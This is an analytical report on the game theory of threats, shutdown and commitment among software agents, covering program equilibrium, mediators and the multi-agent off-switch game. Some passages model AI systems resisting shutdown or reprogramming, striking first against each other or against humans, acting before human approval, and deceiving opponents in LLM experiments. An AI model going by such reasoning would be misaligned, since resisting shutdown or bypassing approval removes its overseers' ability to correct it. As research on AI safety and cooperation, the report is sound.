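*No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) uses a similar sequence of moves but replaces the threat with a restriction on what players may do, based on John Stuart Mill's principle that people's freedom does not extend to harming others. In the two-player version, an outcome takes effect only if both players choose to stay at it. Neither may stay at an outcome that leaves the other worse off than at the reference point, which is initially the outcome where play began.

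Starting from mutual defection, A can now cooperate first without the risk of ending at (1, 4). B would like to stop there, but the principle forbids it because A had 2 at the start. Likewise, A may not stop at (4, 1). Only mutual defection and mutual cooperation remain, and both agents prefer to cooperate. The principle thus serves the same purpose as the promise that was the weak half of A's deterrent threat. Unlike the theory of moves, it also gets the agents out of mutual defection. But it works only if the agents obey it, and their payoffs give them no reason to.

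Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that the result is Pareto efficient whatever the starting point, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The result can still be unfair. If play begins with A exploiting B at (4, 1), every other outcome would make A worse off, so the exploitation continues. The principle would also block Row's threat in game 49 if play began at the equilibrium (2, 4), because settling on (3, 3) would deprive Column of its best outcome.

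## When a threat to shut down, restrict or reassign is credible

A threat can change another agent's behaviour only if the threatener would rather carry it out than do nothing when the other agent defies it, and would rather hold back when the other agent obeys. The second condition matters because an agent that expects to be shut down whatever it does has no reason to obey.

### Reasoning back from the last move

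Both conditions fail in a crisis game that Slantchev (2014) uses as a teaching example in *National Security Strategy*. Player 1 decides whether to escalate a dispute, and Player 2 sees this choice before deciding whether to escalate too. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 escalates | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 escalates | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| Player 1 holds back | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

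Suppose player 2 plans to escalate whatever player 1 does. Player 1 then does better to hold back and get −1 than to escalate and get −5, and player 2 gets 1, its best payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that player 2 would not carry out. If player 1 escalated anyway, player 2 would back down, because it would get −1 instead of −5. Player 2 cannot credibly promise restraint either, because once player 1 has held back, player 2 gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. Player 1 can foresee both responses, so it escalates.

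A Nash equilibrium can contain an empty threat because the threatener never has to act on it. As long as player 1 holds back, player 2's payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done after an escalation. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from some decision onwards. The crisis game has three Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the only subgame perfect one, player 1 escalates and player 2 backs down.

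In finite games where players move in turn and can see every earlier move, backward induction finds all the subgame perfect equilibria and nothing else, as Apt and Simon (2022) prove in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*.

On the shared database, the threat to restrict a defector fails only the first condition, because restricting B in a single round lowers A's payoff by 1 and gains A nothing. B can expect that A won't restrict it, whatever B does, so both agents defect, as they would without the power to restrict.

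People do not always behave as this reasoning predicts. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If offers come in whole percentages, the proposer keeps at least 99% of the sum in a subgame perfect equilibrium, because the other player would rather have 1% than nothing. Apt and Simon note that people often do not play this or any other Nash equilibrium. The listed payoffs do not support a threat that fails the test, but its maker may still carry it out for another reason, such as anger at a low offer.

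### Leaving the restriction to chance

Schelling described a way to use a threat that nobody would deliberately carry out, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener creates a risk of harm, and whether the harm happens is partly outside its control. For example, if a passenger in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other person rows, the threat is hard to believe. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat may then tip over without anyone deciding to capsize it.

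Suppose an automatic monitor reports every defection on the shared database to a busy operator, who restricts some of the offenders. A still loses 1 whenever the operator restricts B. If a restriction follows a defection with probability p, B expects 5 − 4p from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it cooperates if p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.5, these restrictions reduce A's payoff by an average of only 0.5 per defection.

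A needs the monitor, or some other arrangement that makes the decision for it, because A could not create this risk by deciding after the defection. At that point, any chance of restricting B lowers A's expected payoff, so A would choose a probability of 0. Using such an arrangement is therefore a form of commitment.

If the threat always worked, A would not care whether p was 0.5 or 1, because it would never have to restrict B. Schelling points out that threats can fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The target may not have received the message, for instance, or may be unable to comply. Suppose B defects 20% of the time regardless of the threat. A's expected payoff is then 2.3 with p at 0.5 and 2.2 with p at 1. The difference is small because restricting B lowers A's payoff by only 1. If it lowered A's payoff by 10, the figures would be 1.4 and 0.4, and only the weaker threat would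 be better for A than mutual defection, which gives A 1.

Threatening a risk of war instead of certain war may help only slightly. In another lecture from the same course, Slantchev analyzes a confrontation in which a defender does not know whether its challenger is weak or tough. A tough challenger attacks regardless. A threat of certain war is worth making only if the probability of facing a tough challenger is below 80%. A weak challenger backs down only if the risk of war is above 80%, and threatening a risk just above that level raises the limit on the probability of a tough challenger to about 83%. These numbers depend on the payoffs he chose, but the example shows that a threat can easily become too weak to stop a challenger before its risk is low enough for the defender to accept.

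Threats can also be carried out by mistake. Schelling's example is a watchdog that bites trespassers but sometimes also bites innocent passers-by. If B faces a restriction with probability e even when it cooperates, it expects 3 − 4e from cooperating. It then cooperates only if 4(p − e) ≥ 2, so defecting must raise the probability of a restriction by at least 0.5. A monitor that catches 70% of defections but also flags 30% of cooperators would therefore not deter B.

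This gap captures both credibility conditions. If A would never restrict B, both probabilities are 0. If A would always restrict B, both are 1. In either case, B's choice doesn't affect whether A restricts it, so B defects.

### A preference for retaliating

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare views credibility differently from Schelling. In this theory, which he developed with Kilgour, a threat is credible if the player making it prefers conflict to conceding. He argues that Schelling and others modelled nuclear deterrence as Chicken, where conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, so neither would rationally retaliate. They then had to assume that states act rationally when threats deter them and irrationally when they make threats. In perfect deterrence theory, players can differ in whether they prefer to retaliate, and they must choose rationally at every point in the game.

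The theory separates credibility from capability. A threat is capable if the threatened player would be worse off defying it and having it carried out than leaving things as they are. In a single round, A's threat is capable because B would get 1 if it defected and was restricted, instead of the 3 it gets now. The threat is not credible, because A would get −1 by restricting B and 0 by not doing so. A restriction that took less than 2 from B would not be capable, because B would still gain from defecting.

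Zagare also argues that beyond a certain point, making conflict more damaging does not make deterrence more likely to succeed. This is right if B is sure that A will act, since a restriction that takes 4 from B already deters it. The argument is less convincing if B has doubts. If B thinks A has only a 10% chance of acting, a restriction that takes 4 gives B an expected loss of 0.4, which doesn't deter it, but one that takes 40 gives B an expected loss of 4, which does. Heavier punishment can therefore make up for some doubt, provided it doesn't make A more reluctant to act.

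Under Zagare's definition of credibility, deterrence can succeed without a credible threat. In one of his examples, a challenger can make a demand, the defender can concede or resist, and the challenger can then fight or back down. Conflict is the worst outcome for both. The challenger would therefore back down if the defender resisted, so the defender would resist, and the challenger makes no demand. Zagare does not count the defender's threat as credible, because the defender prefers conceding to conflict. The threat is credible in the sense used for the database, because the defender would in fact resist. The disagreement is partly about words, but the example also shows that deterrence depends on what the challenger would do if the defender resisted. If the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails.

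Zagare supports his view with research on states, such as Danilovic's (2002) finding that a state's regional interests predicted the outcome of deterrence better than the bargaining tactics that Schelling and others recommended. Zagare is reviewing the evidence for a theory he helped to create, and software agents may not behave like states. Still, the finding is a reason to look first at what a threatener stands to lose by leaving defiance unpunished.

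### Repeated play

A loses nothing by leaving a defection unpunished if the agents play only one round, but it may lose B's future cooperation if they will meet again. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now. The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. A payoff of x in every later round is worth xd/(1 − d) now.

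Assume that a restriction brings B back to cooperation and that, if A tolerates a defection, both agents defect from then on. After a defection, A gets −1 now and 3 in each later round if it restricts B, or 0 now and 1 in each later round if it does nothing. Restricting therefore lowers A's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in every later round, so A does at least as well by restricting when 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/3. A still has no reason to restrict B when B cooperates, so the threat then meets both conditions.

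Agents that could not restrict each other would need to be more patient. If their only punishment were to defect forever, a defector would get 5 once and then 1 a round, instead of 3 throughout, and cooperating would be at least as good as defecting only if d were at least 1/2. The power to restrict thus makes cooperation possible when d is between 1/3 and 1/2. It also lets the agents recover from a defection after one round of reduced payoffs.

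The weak point is the assumption that tolerance leads to lasting defection. If B would return to cooperating anyway, A has no reason to restrict it, and B can defect again whenever it likes. Both agents would also rather overlook a lapse than defect forever, so if they can talk, they may agree to overlook it, which would remove A's reason to punish. The other assumption, that restricting B restores cooperation, can be relaxed much further. At d = 0.9, restoring cooperation is worth 18 to A, so a one-in-18 chance of restoring it is enough to justify a restriction.

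Cooperation would fail if both agents knew which round was the last. In that round A has no future cooperation to protect and would not restrict B, so both agents defect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change this, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Apt and Simon illustrate the problem with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If both always continued, they would end with 6 and 5. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the first player stops at once, and they get 1 and 0. Apt and Simon note that critics sometimes use this odd result to question subgame perfection. For agents on a shared task, the result suggests that threats will be more credible if neither agent knows when the task will end.

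A may also have reason to restrict an agent it will never meet again, because others are watching. Slantchev describes how a state may accept a large loss today to keep a reputation that prevents greater losses later. This works only if the state cares enough about the future, expects a long interaction, and can carry its reputation into related disputes, all of which he considers hard to achieve. On the shared database, suppose that restricting B persuades one onlooker to cooperate with A in the next round, when both would otherwise have defected. A loses 1 and gains 2d, so the restriction is worthwhile if d is at least 1/2. But the onlooker has to know that B defected first, and it has to recognise A when they meet. Recognition may be difficult among software agents, since their operators can rename, copy or retrain them.

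Reassignment creates the opposite problem. If A gains 1 overall by taking over some of B's work, its threat in a single round meets the first condition but fails the second, because A will take the work whether or not B cooperates. If the lost work is worth 4 to B, B gets 1 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so it defects.

The value of future cooperation, which can make A punish a defector at a loss, can also stop A from taking work from a cooperating B for profit. If taking the work leads to lasting defection, A gains 1 now and gives up 2 in every later round, so it holds back if d is at least 1/3, the same threshold as before. This assumes that A can take the work only once and that B can still respond by defecting.

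### Shutting down an agent that is needed or replaceable

Whether a threat of shutdown is credible depends on how well A would do without B. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose A can permanently shut B down at the end of a round, which reduces A's payoff by c = 1. From the next round on, A earns v per round, including the value of any replacement for B. Let P = 1 be what A earns per round if both agents defect, and R = 3 what it earns if both cooperate.

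Suppose B has just defected, and A expects both to keep defecting if it does nothing. Shutting B down is then worth −c + vd/(1 − d), and doing nothing is worth Pd/(1 − d). A prefers to shut B down if v ≥ P + k, where k = c(1 − d)/d. The term k is the cost of the shutdown spread over all later rounds. If B has cooperated, A compares v with R instead, and it holds back if v ≤ R + k. Both conditions hold when

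P + k ≤ v ≤ R + k.

At d = 0.9, k is 0.11, which gives the following results:

| What A earns per round without B | If B defects | If B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.11 | A keeps B | A keeps B |
| Between 1.11 and 3.11 | A shuts B down | A keeps B |
| More than 3.11 | A shuts B down | A shuts B down |

If B is indispensable, A cannot credibly threaten to shut it down, because even a defecting B is better for A than no B. B might, for example, be the only agent able to maintain the database. A's promise to keep a cooperating B is not credible if B is dispensable, meaning that A would do better alone, as might happen when a newer agent can do B's work more cheaply. B then expects a shutdown whatever it does, so it defects and takes 5 in its last round instead of 3. Between these extremes, B has good reason to cooperate, because at d = 0.9 lasting cooperation is worth 30 to it, while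 defecting brings 5 and then nothing.

The width of the range is always R - P, which is 2 here, so the more A gains from cooperation, the wider the range in which a threat is credible. Impatience only shifts the range upwards. At d = 0.5 it runs from 2 to 4, because the loss from a shutdown comes now and the benefits come later.

B may gain by being easier to replace. If nothing else sustains cooperation, an indispensable B ends up in mutual defection and gets 1 a round, while a B that A can credibly threaten gets 3. But if A's alternatives improve and v rises from 3 to 3.2, A no longer has reason to keep its promise, and a B that expects this has reason to defect beforehand.

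Having a milder punishment available can also weaken the threat of shutdown. Suppose A can restrict B instead and expects this to restore cooperation. Either act lowers A's payoff by 1, but A earns 3 a round after a restriction, so it prefers shutdown only if v is at least 3. The credible range shrinks from 1.11–3.11 to 3–3.11. Schelling described the same effect in nuclear strategy, where being ready to fight limited wars may weaken the threat of massive retaliation because it leaves a lesser evil available. A loses little as long as restrictions work. If B learns to put up with them, shutdown becomes credible again over the original range.

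### When both agents hold the switch

Now suppose that each agent can shut the other down, with v = 2 and d = 0.9. Both threats are credible, since 2 lies within the range. But each agent can also shut the other down before it has done anything wrong. Counting from the next round, shutting B down now is worth −1 + 18 = 17 to A. Lasting cooperation is worth 27 to A if neither agent shuts the other down, but A gets nothing if B shuts it down first.

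If A thinks B will strike with probability q, waiting is worth 27(1 − q) to A and striking first is worth 17. A does better to strike first once q is above 10/27, or about 0.37, and the same is true of B. An agent that trusted its partner completely would wait, so the situation resembles the Stag Hunt, and reassurance can help.

The less the agents need each other, the less fear it takes to make one strike first. At v = 1.11, the bottom of the credible range, striking first is worth 9, and A strikes only if q is above 2/3. At v = 3.11, the top of the range, striking is worth as much as lasting cooperation, so the slightest fear is enough. These figures assume that an agent that decides to strike always does so before the other can. If both could strike at once, with an even chance of surviving and a payoff of 0 for the loser, the threshold for q at v = 2 would rise from 0.37 to 0.54.

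Schelling studied this problem as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In one of his examples, a householder meets an armed burglar, and each may shoot for fear that the other will. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth h, which is less than 1. Each side has a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality, and both sides know these probabilities. Peace is stable as long as both probabilities are below 1 − h. Dividing the database payoffs by 27 makes h equal to 0.63 and gives the same limit of 0.37.

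Schelling found that in this model the two fears do not build up gradually, with A fearing B, B fearing A's fear, and so on. Neither side has any further reason to attack if both probabilities are below the limit, but both attack if either is above it. For example, two agents that each malfunction 10% of the time would go on cooperating. If one of them malfunctioned 40% of the time, the other would strike first to protect itself, and the unreliable agent, knowing this, would try to strike even sooner.

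The result changes if the players act from nervousness instead of calculation. Each player's fear makes it more likely to shoot, which frightens the other, so the danger can grow step by step. Which model better fits a learned agent depends on whether training has made it switch abruptly to striking at some level of danger or become gradually more likely to strike as the danger grows.

In Schelling's model, a player can gain by making its own surprise attacks less effective or by paying for the other side's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business. In the shared database example, if a strike worked only half the time and was worth nothing when it failed, its value would fall to 8.5 and the threshold for q would rise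 to 0.69.

Retaliation after a strike would be a stronger safeguard. Slantchev describes how the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear forces that could survive a first attack and strike back, which removed much of the reason to attack first. Two agents might get a similar effect if each shutdown order took effect only after a delay long enough for the target to shut down the sender in return. Shutting the other agent down first would then leave A with −1 instead of 17. Either agent could still punish a defection with shutdown, but it could expect to be shut down too, so the original threat would no longer be credible.

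Agents may also rush to act first when neither has power over the other. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that can act immediately, wait for human approval or switch themselves off. Humans hold the switch, so no agent can threaten another with shutdown. The paper builds on earlier work on single agents, which found that an agent unsure of what people want has reason to wait, because a rational human will stop it if its action would be harmful. An agent that prefers to wait for approval is called corrigible.

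Their main illustration has two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Leaving out the option of switching off, the payoffs are these:

| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the other system is switched off, a system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is corrigible on its own. If both are running, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act. With these payoffs, a system does better by acting if it thinks the probability that the other will act is above 2/3.

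Agrawal and colleagues also prove more general results for agents that share the same true payoff but may hold different beliefs about it. If the value of both agents acting is the sum of what each action is worth alone, agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. Small departures from this sum can change the result. In one example, an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4 and would wait if it were alone. If acting together adds 0.15, it prefers to act when it expects the other agent to act.

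Under the paper's strict standard, a group counts as incorrigible if even one equilibrium has an agent that prefers not to wait, although in the cable example both systems get twice as much in the equilibrium where they do wait. The payoffs are meant to build intuition, and the model leaves out communication and learning, either of which might help the systems coordinate on waiting. Faster human decisions might also help, since a system that acts first gains its advantage while the other is still waiting for approval.

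## Commitment through readable code, contracts and mediators

An agent that would rather not carry out its threat can still make the threat credible by giving up the ability to back down. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling noted the paradox that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by reducing its own freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

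On the shared database, A could install a script that cuts B's quota whenever B defects, and then delete its own access to the script. A would still lose 1 if the script restricted B, but A accepts this risk because B will cooperate if it knows about the script. The script has to be in place before B chooses, and B has to know that A can't switch it off. Clifton notes in the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda that a large enough penalty for backing down, like the one in the earlier example, would also make the threat credible.

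The script binds A only to its threat, so B still needs a binding promise that A will cooperate too.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program can contain both a threat and a promise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the basic construction to work from the 1980s in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023).

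Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. The players' programs receive each other's source code, run, and output "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs then come from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma table. Suppose both agents submit a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text through a standard trick called quining, or the players can simply supply the text as an input.)

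Both programs find a match and cooperate, so each agent gets 3. If B keeps this program, A's alternatives are these:

| A submits | B's program | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | cooperates | 3 |
| A program that always defects | defects | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | 0 |
| The same program with one extra space | defects | 1 |

Any change to A's program makes B's program defect, after which A can get at most 1. In the ordinary game, A could get 5 by defecting while B cooperated. Here A cannot change its behaviour without first changing its program's text, and B's program reacts to that text.

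The programs work even if neither agent has the power to restrict the other. They bind each agent to its promise to cooperate with a cooperator, which was the weak half of A's deterrent threat. They also fix in advance what happens off the equilibrium path, when the texts differ, so neither agent has to decide then.

However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, A can get no more than 1 whatever it submits. The agents still have to settle on the cooperative program, and on exactly the same text for it.

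That requirement makes the scheme fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up their own town at 3. If neither cares about the other's town, each gets 40,000 units when both give to the climate and 30,000 when both give locally. A fund that gives locally while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The funds' programs would probably contain code about their own towns, so they would fail the test even if both funds were willing to cooperate.

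### Cooperation between programs that differ

A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to vet each of them in advance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead describe FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

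When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and so they do.

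The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages can cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it a payoff 2 lower than defecting would. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before cooperating. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

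These programs search through proofs, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are often very inefficient. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program from Oesterheld's earlier work. It cooperates with 1% probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends, after 100 steps on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. An opponent that always defected would get an average of 1.04 instead of 3.

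### What commitments can sustain

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) proved how much two players can achieve with commitments that depend on each other's commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for programs, which is that players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a single round. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

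In the shared database without restrictions, each agent can secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. Commitments can therefore support payoffs of 3 for each agent, but also 1 for each, or about 4.33 for A and 1 for B. In the last case, both agents would cooperate a third of the time, and A would exploit B the rest of the time. B would accept this because A's program would otherwise defect.

Mutual cooperation was sustainable without the power to restrict, but adding that power makes worse outcomes for B sustainable too. If A both defects and restricts, B can get no more than −3, so the theorem now allows any feasible outcome that gives B at least that much, including the extortionate one in which A gets 5 and B gets 0.

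Kalai and colleagues assume that commitments bind, that each player's commitment can depend on the other's, and that the players know the payoffs. Committing is voluntary in their model, since each player may also play the original game as it stands. Binding commitments are hard to make in practice. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that play a game by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but without further checks neither knows whether that code controls the hand that presses the button.

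Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that an agent's owner may also change its code after the other side has inspected it. Retraining a learned agent would have the same effect. They discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that let outsiders verify which code is running inside. They cite evidence that this protection slows language models on one type of Nvidia chip by at most 7%, though researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. Proof that a particular neural network is running would still not show what the network will do when B defects. FairBot's method needs code that another program can reason about, and nobody can yet work out a large network's behaviour from its parameters in that way.

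### Contracts and mediators

An agent whose code nobody can read may still commit itself by giving a third party power over it. In a contract, that party is usually a court. Suppose A and B agree that an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator damages of 3. The defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any damages above 2 would have this effect, and the court would never have to collect them.

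A mediator can go further and act for the players. Suppose each agent can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both use it, and defects for an agent that uses it alone. If B uses the mediator, A gets 3 by also using it. If A acts alone instead, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B doesn't use the mediator, A gets the same payoff from using it as from defecting. So using the mediator is never worse for A than acting alone, and the agents' programs don't need to match.

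Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediators at an earlier stage, when people choose which agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two firms bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second firm uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the first firm gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses 0.05, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement. Both firms would do better than in the original equilibrium if they used expensive models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23.

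A mediator can also influence behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. For example, two agents have to agree on a message format. If both use ordinary language, Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. If both use a structured format, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 5. If the formats differ, each gets −2. The mediator promises Player 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language while Player 2 uses the structured format. Player 1 now does better with ordinary language whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 uses it too, and the mediator owes nothing.

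The unpaid bonus works like a successful threat, because the players avoid the situation that would trigger it. But a promise that costs nothing can only select an outcome that is already an equilibrium, such as either matching format, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one. To sustain cooperation with rewards alone, the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round, whereas a credible fine of more than 2 for defecting would cost it nothing as long as both agents cooperated.

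All these arrangements need a third party that will carry out its role. Schlegel and Sun note that contracts leave some cases open and are costly to enforce, and that mediators may use what they learn for their own benefit. If imposing a fine would leave the mediator worse off, its threat to do so has the same credibility problem as A's.

### Rights for AI systems that their owners can shut down

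Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, extend the argument for contracts to humans and future AI systems that have conflicting goals and can each disable or destroy the other. They argue that under present law the two sides will probably face a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting means attacking. Under that law, AI systems are their owners' property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has reason to switch the system off or reprogram it. The system has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act against it.

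Such a system is dispensable in the sense used in the earlier shutdown calculation, because its owner would do better to replace it even if it cooperated. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening it with legal penalties achieves little, since it already expects to be shut down. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help on its own, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense.

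They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They concede that a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to remain peaceful.

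The two database agents that can shut each other down can illustrate this mechanism, with figures that are not Salib and Goldstein's. Suppose each agent would earn 4 a round without the other, instead of the 2 assumed earlier, and that each has an even chance of surviving if both strike. With the other assumptions unchanged, the payoffs from the next round onwards are:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
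| A waits | 27, 27 | 0, 35 |
| A strikes | 35, 0 | 17.5, 17.5 |

Striking is best for each agent whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose trade raises the value of cooperation from 3 to 6 a round. If both wait, each gets 54, more than the 35 it would get by striking. The game now resembles the Stag Hunt. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, but also for both to strike, and A would still strike if it thought B was more than 52% likely to do so.

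One objection to the proposal is that the gains from trade may not keep up with the gains from attacking. In the example, striking becomes the best choice again once an agent could earn more than about 6.1 a round alone. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to give people something to sell for a long time, since even an AI system that was better at everything could gain by leaving some tasks to humans. This explains why trading with people could be better than ignoring them, but an AI system able to defeat them would compare trade with taking their land, energy and computers.

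Enforcement is also a problem, because the human institutions that would enforce the contracts belong to one of the two sides. People could repeal the rights whenever they expected to gain from it, which is close to Salib and Goldstein's own objection to a right against shutdown. Trade gives people a reason to keep their word, but only while it is worth more to them than the alternative. The proposal therefore seems more convincing when AI systems and humans depend on each other than when one side expects to win a conflict with few losses.

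### Language models that write and read strategies

Until recently, most work on program equilibrium was theoretical. One of the few earlier experiments found that reinforcement learners transparent to each other did not settle on cooperation. Language models can read and write code, which makes larger experiments possible.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategies written as code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

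This is encouraging for promises, but the test didn't cover threats. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes every defection behave identically towards an agent that never defects, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell which programs it could safely exploit.

In the main experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two players over ten successive matches, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Each match was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the shared database. Before writing a program, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play. During the match, each program could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where that would help.

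The cooperative agents, deceptive agents and plain score-maximisers all generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation where types with above-average scores became more common, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain score-maximisers took over completely.

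The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The cooperation therefore seems to come more from ordinary reciprocity over repeated rounds than from commitments that programs could verify by reading each other's code. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but their evolutionary test compares only three types of agent.

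Lin and colleagues also had o4-mini read an opponent's program, but used it to write the best possible program to play against it. The two agents took turns rewriting their programs, with feedback on errors and scores. In three small games where both agents always receive the same payoff, they quickly found the best joint outcome, with combined payoffs reaching the maximums of 6 and 22 in two of the games. In a harder game, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in later stages.

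Because the agents' interests coincided throughout, neither had reason to threaten the other. The method would also fail in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program doesn't read that code, so the opponent always does best by defecting. Cooperation in program equilibrium requires a program that reacts to changes in the other side's code.

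### When both sides commit

The power to commit can also leave both agents worse off. Suppose each agent can irrevocably commit to defect, and to restrict the other unless the other cooperates. If only one does this, it extorts the other as described earlier. If both do, both defect and restrict each other, and each gets 1 − 1 − 4 = −4.

| | B does not commit | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A does not commit | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
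| A commits | 5, 0 | −4, −4 |

This is a game of Chicken, which the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda uses to model such commitments. A does better to commit if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits half the time. Both therefore commit in a quarter of cases, getting −4 each, and each averages 0.5 overall, less than the 1 it would get if neither could commit.

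The agent that visibly commits first gets 5, so both have a reason to hurry. This creates a commitment race, in which each agent may bind itself before learning what the other is doing. Resisting a threat also depends on committing first. If B binds itself to defect whatever A does, and A finds out before committing, A has no reason to make its threat, because carrying it out would reduce A's payoff from 1 to 0. But if A has already committed, B gets −3.

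The agenda suggests that agents commit more carefully, carrying out a threat only if the other agent rejects a reasonable division of the gains. On the database, each agent could bind itself to cooperate with any agent that had made the same commitment, and to defect against and restrict any other. Two such agents would get 3 each. But the agents might disagree about what is reasonable or estimate the payoffs differently, and then both would carry out their threats. Safe Pareto improvements are another attempt to reduce the losses from threats that are carried out.

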